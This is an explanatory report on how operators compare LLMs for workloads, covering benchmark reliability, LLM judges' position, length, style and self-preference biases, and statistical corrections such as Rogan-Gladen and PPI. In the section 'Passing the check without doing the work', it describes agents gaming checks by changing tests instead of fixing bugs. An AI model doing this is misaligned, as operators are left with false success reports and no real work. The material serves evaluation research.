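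Some models do have strengths in particular kinds of work. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though this may be based on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis which found that Claude models were often strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. Zhu also predicted scores slightly better from several factors than from one, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%, but only with some statistical methods.

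The most recent study found little specialization that an operator could use. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, collected answers from 26 models on 17 benchmarks and described them with one ability θ per model and one difficulty d per request. In this model, known as the Rasch model, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

They found the models' specialities too weak for a router to exploit. Li and colleagues had found that different models led in different domains, but mainly among 20 models of similar size, where small specialities can decide which model ranks first.

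The same formula shows why a general factor says so little about which model to use for which workload. Take a strong model with an ability of 3 and a cheaper one with an ability of 1:

| Difficulty of the request | Strong model succeeds | Cheaper model succeeds | Lead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 6 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The strong model is better at every difficulty, so the overall ranking is always right. But its lead is largest when the difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, and almost disappears on requests that are very easy or nearly impossible. An operator who accepts a loss of up to 5 points can use the cheaper model at both ends but needs the strong one in the middle. The operator can't tell from the models' overall scores where its workloads fall on this scale.

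If specialization is weak, the operator has fewer numbers to estimate. A full quality table for 10 models and 20 workloads has 200 entries, but 30 numbers might predict most of them: one ability score per model and one difficulty score per workload. The ability scores could come from public benchmarks. The difficulty scores would have to come from the operator's own requests, and a single score would only crudely summarize a workload that mixes easy and hard requests. The evidence for weak specialization comes entirely from benchmarks, so it can't rule out a strength that matters only in one company's work, such as skill in an unusual programming language.

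### The setup is part of the score

A model's score can depend as much on the test setup as on the choice of model. In one of Bommarito's tests, four language models sorted documents by subject without any worked examples. Changing the prompt and the length limit moved one model's score by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different prompts also worked best for different models, so a test that gives every model the same prompt can favour one of them.

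Agents depend on even more software, which gives the model its tools, keeps track of its progress and turns its answers into actions. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably nine benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and agent software, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, because a model that leads with one agent program may fall behind with another. Most of the benchmarks had results for only two agent programs, so the figures for the models themselves are very uncertain.

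Adding test tasks does little to solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models with more agent programs would help much more. An operator who has already chosen its agent software can simply test every candidate model with it and treat each combination as a separate choice.

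### Passing the check without doing the work

Most of the attempts that METR's maintainers rejected were honest but fell short. An agent can also pass a check by cheating, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the bug, and its score then includes a success that gave the operator nothing.

Undetected cheating can change which model gets the work if some models cheat more often than others. Suppose one model cheated on 1% of a company's coding tasks and another on 8%, and every such run passed the tests. Cheating would then add 7 percentage points more to the second model's score than to the first's, which is more than twice the tolerance in the running example. Reading a sample of the code changes that passed might reveal the problem.

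## How accurate are LLM judges?

Operators can check code with tests and arithmetic against exact answers, but most support answers and summaries have no such check, so operators often use an LLM judge to grade them. When operators choose a model for a task, the judge's overall accuracy matters less than which models its mistakes favour, because mistakes can change the choice only if they change the gaps between the models' scores.

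### How a judge works

A judge's prompt contains the user's request, one or two answers and the grading instructions, and a program reads the verdict from the judge's reply.

In single scoring, the judge rates one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same request or declares a tie. With a rubric, it checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer to a medical question recommends calling an ambulance. The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted by importance. The prompt for any of these methods can also include a reference answer, which the judge treats as correct.

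Pairwise results are the hardest to use in a quality table because a win rate doesn't measure the difference in success rates, which both allocation rules require. For example, two models might both solve 90% of support requests, yet one could win most comparisons because its answers are friendlier.

### Agreement, repeatability and position bias

Raw agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a person's. Even a judge that guesses will match some of them, so researchers also use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

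κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the person use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the judge and the person each call half of the answers good. By chance, both would say "good" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and "bad" on another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. If they actually agree on 85%, then

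κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports nearly this result for two people who graded answers about videos and agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.693. Raw agreement is more misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

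Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same answers again. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, evaluators show the judge every pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the answer in first position half the time, so the bias is how far the actual share is from 0.5. Evaluators also report the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changes with the order.

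### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from small open models to some of the strongest models of early 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. All judges made pairwise comparisons with the same prompt template.

The comparisons came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of open-ended answers, labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs labelled for correctness, on subjects such as mathematics and code. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. The next table shows seven of the judges.

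| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
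| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. JudgeBench separates them, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875 across the 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and this 15-place drop is the largest change in rank (the figure is 14 in the paper's abstract, but 15 in the main text, and the published kappas support 15). Eleven judges moved by four places or more.

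Many of these changes in rank mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed in kappa by only 0.006 on average. But Llama's raw agreement fell from 84% to 66%, on a test where guessing would give about 50%. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people like can still be poor at telling which answer is correct. An operator who wants to know whether support answers are correct should therefore test the judge on correctness.

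Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. A bias of 0.192 means the answer in the favoured position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a judge can be very consistent because it repeats the same mistake. The order of the answers mattered more on harder questions. On JudgeBench, it changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 38% of pairs, but Claude Opus 4.6's on only 2%.

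If one model's answers always come first, position bias favours or harms that model. If the order is random, the bias affects all models alike but pulls their win rates towards 50%, which makes real differences look smaller. Position bias is only one source of error. Khosravi and Huo measured GPT-4o mini's errors as a judge on LMArena votes and found that showing it both orders hardly reduced them.

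Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' reasoning before the verdict. This probably lowered their accuracy most on JudgeBench, where a judge may have to work out the answer. The newest judges they tested date from March 2026, so current models with reasoning switched on may do considerably better.

### How ties affect the agreement figures

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but their raw agreement figures also leave out pairs that people called a tie, which kappa seems to include.

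The figures themselves suggest this. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer and tie), chance agreement is 1/3. An agreement of 85% would then give

κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78,

but the study pairs 85% with a kappa of about 0.48. Working backwards, a kappa of 0.48 requires an agreement of 0.333 + 0.48 × 0.667 = 0.65. So about 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 would come from ties and only 17 from chance.

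In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) independently tested five of the same judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. With a basic prompt and ties counted, raw agreement was between 58% and 66%. Norman and colleagues, who left ties out, found agreement between 82.5% and 84.3% for the same five judges.

These judges are therefore better at picking the answer people prefer than a kappa of 0.48 suggests, but they often pick a winner when people see no difference. This does little harm if those picks are split evenly between the models. If the judge makes them by length or formatting, it favours the model whose length or formatting it prefers.

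### Length and style

In the 21-judge study, answer length had almost no effect on verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik isolated the effect of length with 50 pairs in which the longer answer added words but no facts. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

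The two studies' results may differ because padding can decide between otherwise equal answers but has little influence when one is clearly better. An operator comparing models of similar quality should therefore take Soumik's result seriously. The studies also used different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

Single scores may be less sensitive to length. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added different flaws to 50 good answers. Padding lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10, while factual errors lowered it to 4.00. However, the original answers already scored close to 10, so a preference for length could not have raised their scores much.

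Style had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. He gave the judges the same content once as plain prose and once with markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Markdown may be easier for people to read, so two people judged 30 of these pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is large. If a company sends its support answers as plain text messages, a judge that favors markdown would score a model higher for formatting that customers never see.

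### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

An operator's strongest model is often both the judge and one of the candidates. Judges frequently give their own answers higher scores, but this isn't necessarily bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality to tell whether a judge is biased.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares LLM judges' predictions with the results of automated tests. Twelve models wrote code for 177 problems and predicted whether each piece of code, including code from the other models, would pass each test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 had wrongly predicted a pass 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models.

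GPT-5's predictions were 97% accurate overall, so these mistakes were rare. Part of the difference arose because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot. When the researchers compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest group. The overall ratio was below 2 for the two Claude judges. On a test of following simple instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant preference.

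In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. They took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and asked it to choose between its answer and a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses this wrong answer just as often, its mistake doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

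On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 68%. But it also favoured other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 51%, so only 17 points were self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference. After correction for that uncertainty, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the remaining bias tended to be greater in the larger ones, so GPT-5 could still have a real preference for its own answers.

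*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own writing from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each repeatedly chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After these changes, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, one analysis found a preference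 of 0.18 points, but another that let the effect differ between judges found none. The selections contained no text by the models, so the experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar phrasing.

### Labels and model families

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They used pairs of selections that the judge had scored about equally when it didn't know the source. Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. The judges also scored research proposals about 0.2 points higher overall on a 10-point scale when the proposals were labelled as their own, but slightly lower on feasibility.

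An operator can easily prevent this by removing model names and phrases such as "your previous answer" from the grading prompt. The problem is more likely to go unnoticed when an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation, because the history shows which work is its own.

A judge's preference for other models in its family is harder to establish. Pombal and colleagues had their twelve models grade one another on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 rubric criteria. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. The smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100. Two larger Gemma judges overrated that smallest model by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but two Llama judges and two Qwen judges overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9 points, so the larger Gemma judges' scores are weak evidence of family preference.

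GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.9 points, so some of that difference may be quality that the panel missed. GPT-5 also overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 2.0 points. In a choice between the two, GPT-5's scores would favour itself by 2.6 points rather than 4.6, which is still most of a 3-point tolerance.

### How well the remedies work

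Soumik tested several changes to the grading procedure. He showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and declared a tie if its verdicts differed, had it score five criteria first, or told it to reason step by step. He also tested all three together. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing and ties never occur. The table shows his five judges' average agreement with human labels.

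| Method | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic prompt | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both orders | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Five criteria | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three combined | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Judging each pair of answers in both orders reduced agreement on LLMBar because every tie counted as an error. This is a smaller problem for an operator comparing two models, because they can give each model half a win when the verdicts differ. Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that raised the average on both benchmarks by more than a point. It also reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting all answers to plain text before grading would remove that preference.

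The gains varied greatly between judges. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points but did not raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A more expensive judge is not always more accurate. The best result, 71.0%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about 15 times the cost.

Reasoning is a less reliable remedy for self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their stricter comparison and got inconsistent results, with some Qwen models favouring themselves more after reasoning.

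A panel of judges from different families also reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as each member and less biased, but some bias remained. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using a judge from a model family that is not in the comparison. This may not remove the bias entirely, because different families learn from overlapping data.

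Examples in the grading prompt can introduce errors. Ahmad and colleagues gave a small Llama judge four worked examples and varied how many had the verdict "yes". With two "yes" and two "no" examples, the judge accepted about 55% of the answers in one dataset, close to the 56.5% that people accepted. With three "yes" examples, it accepted 86%, but there was no corresponding drop with three "no" examples. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples had mostly "yes" verdicts, but balancing the examples takes no extra effort.

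Even with balanced examples, this judge would have been nearly useless for comparing models. In one run it accepted 40 of the 87 bad answers and rejected 42 of the 113 good ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average score was accurate. But at these error rates, a model with a fraction q of good answers would score about 0.46 + 0.17q, and a real lead of 10 percentage points would appear as 1.7. An accurate average score therefore doesn't show that a judge can compare models.

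### Answers to problems the judge can't solve

Without further help, a judge has to solve the problem or find the mistake to tell whether an answer is correct. If it can't, a wrong answer may look as convincing as the right one. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, was close to guessing when it judged answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A gap in knowledge can also lead the judge and a candidate model to the same wrong answer, and adding more judges helps only if they don't share that gap.

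Judging is much easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to Korean math exam questions with the correct answer in its prompt. Its grades matched a simple program's on 99.31% of the about 70,000 answers that the program could also check. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a person and a judge with reference answers agreed 98% to 100% of the time on factual questions. These answers were short, so the judges had little to interpret.

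Some judges ignore the reference answer if it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen 3's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3% in the ordinary version and from 99.0% to 85.2% in a version that reasons before answering. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

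A judge might ignore its reference answer when facts have changed since its training. For example, if a well-known company changes its refund policy, the judge might reject answers that follow the new policy, even if the reference states it. Judges ignored references more often when the replacement answer was a well-known name, so they may be less likely to ignore references about obscure internal rules.

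An executable check, such as a software test, removes the need for a judge to estimate whatever the check covers. In the coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues, judges predicted individual test results with 46% to 97% accuracy, while running the tests would have given the exact results. But tests can miss things that matter. METR found that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

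Where no check can run on every answer, the wording of the question put to the judge can make a large difference to its accuracy. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that models gave to people whose requests had been denied. An exact check showed whether following each explanation would get the request approved. The paper measured accuracy as the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance.

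When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their accuracy was only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an accuracy of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The two better judges also ranked the 20 models that wrote the explanations in almost the same order as the check did. A cheap current judge can therefore be very accurate when asked the right question, but an operator needs some trusted answers to find out which judge and which question work.

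### Shared errors and errors specific to one model

For allocation, the important distinction is whether an error affects all candidates alike.

| Error | Shared or specific | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points added to every model | Shared | None |
| Same share of bad answers accepted for every model | Shared | Gaps shrink |
| Position bias with random order | Shared | Win rates move towards 50% |
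| Position bias with one model always first | Specific | That model gains or loses |
| Preference for length or markdown | Specific if the models write differently | Models with that style gain |
| Preference for own answers, own family or an "own" label | Specific | The judge or its relatives gain |
| Mistake that the judge shares with a candidate | Specific | That candidate gains |

Weak judges underrate some models and overrate others, possibly because they miss mistakes in general. On HealthBench, the seven judges from the Gemma and Llama families and the two smaller Qwen models all underrated GPT-5, by 3.3 to 12.5 points. Most of them also overrated the smallest Gemma model, which had more mistakes for them to miss. A weak judge therefore tends to make cheap models look closer to expensive ones than they are.

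In the running example, suppose the judge underrates Large by 0.075, about as much as the largest Gemma judge underrated GPT-5. Large's coding score falls from 0.80 to 0.725, so Medium's 0.70 is within the 0.03 tolerance and Medium gets the coding work. For every 1,000 requests, the company saves $1.40, but 20 fewer succeed.

Suppose Large is the judge and overrates itself by 0.046 on every workload, the same amount GPT-5 overrated itself by on HealthBench. No other model is then within the tolerance on any workload, so Large gets all the work. The bill per 1,000 requests rises from $3.80 to $10, and only 16 more of those requests succeed.

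## Can a small set of human labels correct a judge's scores?

An operator can measure a judge's errors by having people grade some of the same answers the judge graded, called a calibration set. In the simplest case, both the judge and the people pass or fail each answer, and the operator treats the people's grades as correct. The operator can then estimate how people would have graded the many answers that only the judge graded.

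Human grades are imperfect, since even METR's maintainers rejected some code that their own projects had already merged. A correction can make the judge's average match the graders' average, but it can't fix a grading standard that doesn't measure the intended outcome.

### The correction formula

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good answers that it passes. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a model's true success rate is θ, the judge passes a share Se of the good answers and a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so its overall pass rate p is

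p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The formula cannot correct the scores when J is 0, because the judge's verdicts then contain no information about quality.

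The lenient judge in the running example passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, so Se is 0.96, Sp is 0.25 and J is 0.21. It gave Large a score of 0.939 on support. The formula recovers the true rate, (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.90. It also recovers 0.88 for Medium and 0.80 for Small, and Medium gets the support work again.

### When the correction reverses a choice

That judge made the same errors with all three models. Now suppose a company compares two other models, A and B, with a judge that misses more of B's bad answers:

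| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Corrected success rate | 83.3% | 80% |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.60 | 80% | 84% |

The formula gives (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.833 for A and (0.82 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80 for B. B had the higher raw score only because the judge passed 50% of B's bad answers and 30% of A's.

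If the company pools its labels and uses the average specificity of 0.60 for both models, B stays ahead and its lead grows from 2 points to 4. When both models have the same Se and Sp, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so pooling can widen the gap but never reverse the order. A pooled correction can remove a judge's general leniency, which matters for the tolerance rule, but not a preference for one model.

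### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A company has to estimate Se and Sp from its calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes them. It rests on the variance

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

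Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with slight adjustments for small samples.

Judge verdicts are cheap, so the company can make n large enough that the first term almost disappears. The other two terms shrink only when people grade more answers. Dividing by J² then multiplies the standard error by 1.7 when J is 0.6, and by almost 5 when J is 0.21.

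If the company wants an interval 10 points wide for model A and has unlimited judge verdicts, it needs about 580 human labels by this formula, assuming they are split evenly between good and bad answers. It would need only about 210 labels if it ignored the judge and had people grade a random sample of A's answers.

Lee and colleagues mention a case with the same sensitivity and specificity in which about 200 labels bring the interval below 10 points. But the judge there passes only 30% of answers, which is what it would pass if every answer were bad. The estimated success rate is therefore 0, and the interval can't extend below that. Models that an operator would seriously consider succeed much more often, and it takes more labels to get an equally narrow interval for them.

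The paper also works out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 0.85 for a model that succeeds half the time, and about 0.93 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

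The researchers corrected GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on six Arena models, using a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide for an operator with a tolerance of 3 points.

### Getting more from the same labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

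estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (person's grade − judge's grade) on the labelled answers.

If the human pass rate on the labelled answers is 3 percentage points higher than the judge's, the operator adds 3 points to the judge's overall score. The method also works with numerical grades, such as marks from 1 to 10.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

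estimate = people's average on the labelled answers + λ · (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers).

If the judge passes fewer of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled sample was probably harder than usual, so the estimate moves up. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's grades track the human labels. At λ = 0 the operator ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI.

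In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, and that no method of this kind can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. The next table applies their variance formulas to models A and B, assuming that people grade 200 random answers from each model and the judge grades an unlimited number.

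| Method | Standard error for A (points) | Standard error for B (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People's labels only | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Correction formula, separate labels | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| PPI | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The true gap is 3.3 points, so none of these methods can establish with 400 labels that A is better. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the company would need about 1,600 labels per model with PPI++ and 2,100 with human labels alone. If it had to choose now, with 400 labels, it would pick A about 84% of the time with PPI++ and about two-thirds of the time with the correction formula. If it relied on a large number of the judge's raw verdicts, it would almost always pick B.

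PPI and PPI++ assume that people label a random sample of the answers the operator wants to evaluate. Both can fail if the sample isn't random, for example if reviewers mostly label answers that customers complained about. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats non-random labelling as a known cause of PPI failure and includes it in its simulations.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method finds the combination of success rate and the judge's two error rates that makes the observed grades most likely. It keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the labelled answers, and this range narrows as labels accumulate. The method assumes that the judge behaves the same way on labelled and unlabelled answers, and its estimates can be biased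 if the true error rates lie outside the ranges.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. When the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the reduction reached about 30%, equivalent to adding about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, while the full method uses ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the full method comes from these experiments.

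### Which answers should people label?

The correction formula needs both good and bad answers, and a good model produces few bad ones. Among 200 of Large's support answers, only about 20 would be bad. If the true specificity is 0.25, the company's estimate of it could easily be off by 19 points in either direction.

Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing how many good and bad answers to include. The operator first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten answers of each type, to get rough error rates. The most efficient split is then approximately

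m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) · √[ (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) ].

For model A this gives 0.25 · √3 = 0.43, or about 60 bad and 140 good answers out of 200. But nobody knows whether an answer is good until a person has graded it, and people would have to grade about 360 of model A's answers to find 60 bad ones. The rule therefore mainly helps an operator who already has a store of graded answers.

Looking for bad answers only among those the judge has failed ruins the estimate of specificity. The judge has failed every bad answer found this way, so its specificity would appear to be 100%.

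The operator can safely use the judge's verdicts to choose answers if it also changes the calculation. People label a random sample of the passed answers and another of the failed ones, and the operator weights the results by the size of each pile. In the example, 93.75% of A's passed answers are good, and so are 41.7% of its failed ones. The success rate is therefore

0.80 × 0.9375 + 0.20 × 0.417 = 0.833.

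This method needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, and it lets the operator label more of the failed answers, where the judge's verdict is least informative. Like PPI, it requires the labeled answers to come from the same mix as the answers being evaluated.

The operator can reuse the labels after changing the judge or its prompt, because the new judge can grade the same labelled answers. Replacing a candidate model takes more work, because someone has to label the new model's answers.

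### Can several models share one calibration set?

The correction formula seems to offer a way to avoid that expense. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An operator could then estimate both from labels on one model's answers and reuse the estimates for every later model.

PPI's correction doesn't carry over to a model with a different success rate. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 75% of the answers in the calibration set are good. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out, so it passes the correct 75% and PPI makes no correction. If a new model succeeds only 50% of the time, the judge passes 60% of its answers, and PPI leaves that figure unchanged. The formula that adjusts for sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 50%.

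A judge's sensitivity and specificity may change with the model being judged. For example, a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested for such changes on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models then read the reasoning in each answer, without the final letter, and judged whether it was sound and led to the correct choice.

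The answer key supplied the true results. A random third of the questions was the calibration set, and the rest were the test set. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology (points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
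| Correction formula with Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction formula with separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.2 | +13.3 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge, Mistral Large, had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction assumed that the judge passed 99% of correct answers from both models, so it counted Gemma's correct answers as wrong when the judge had rejected them.

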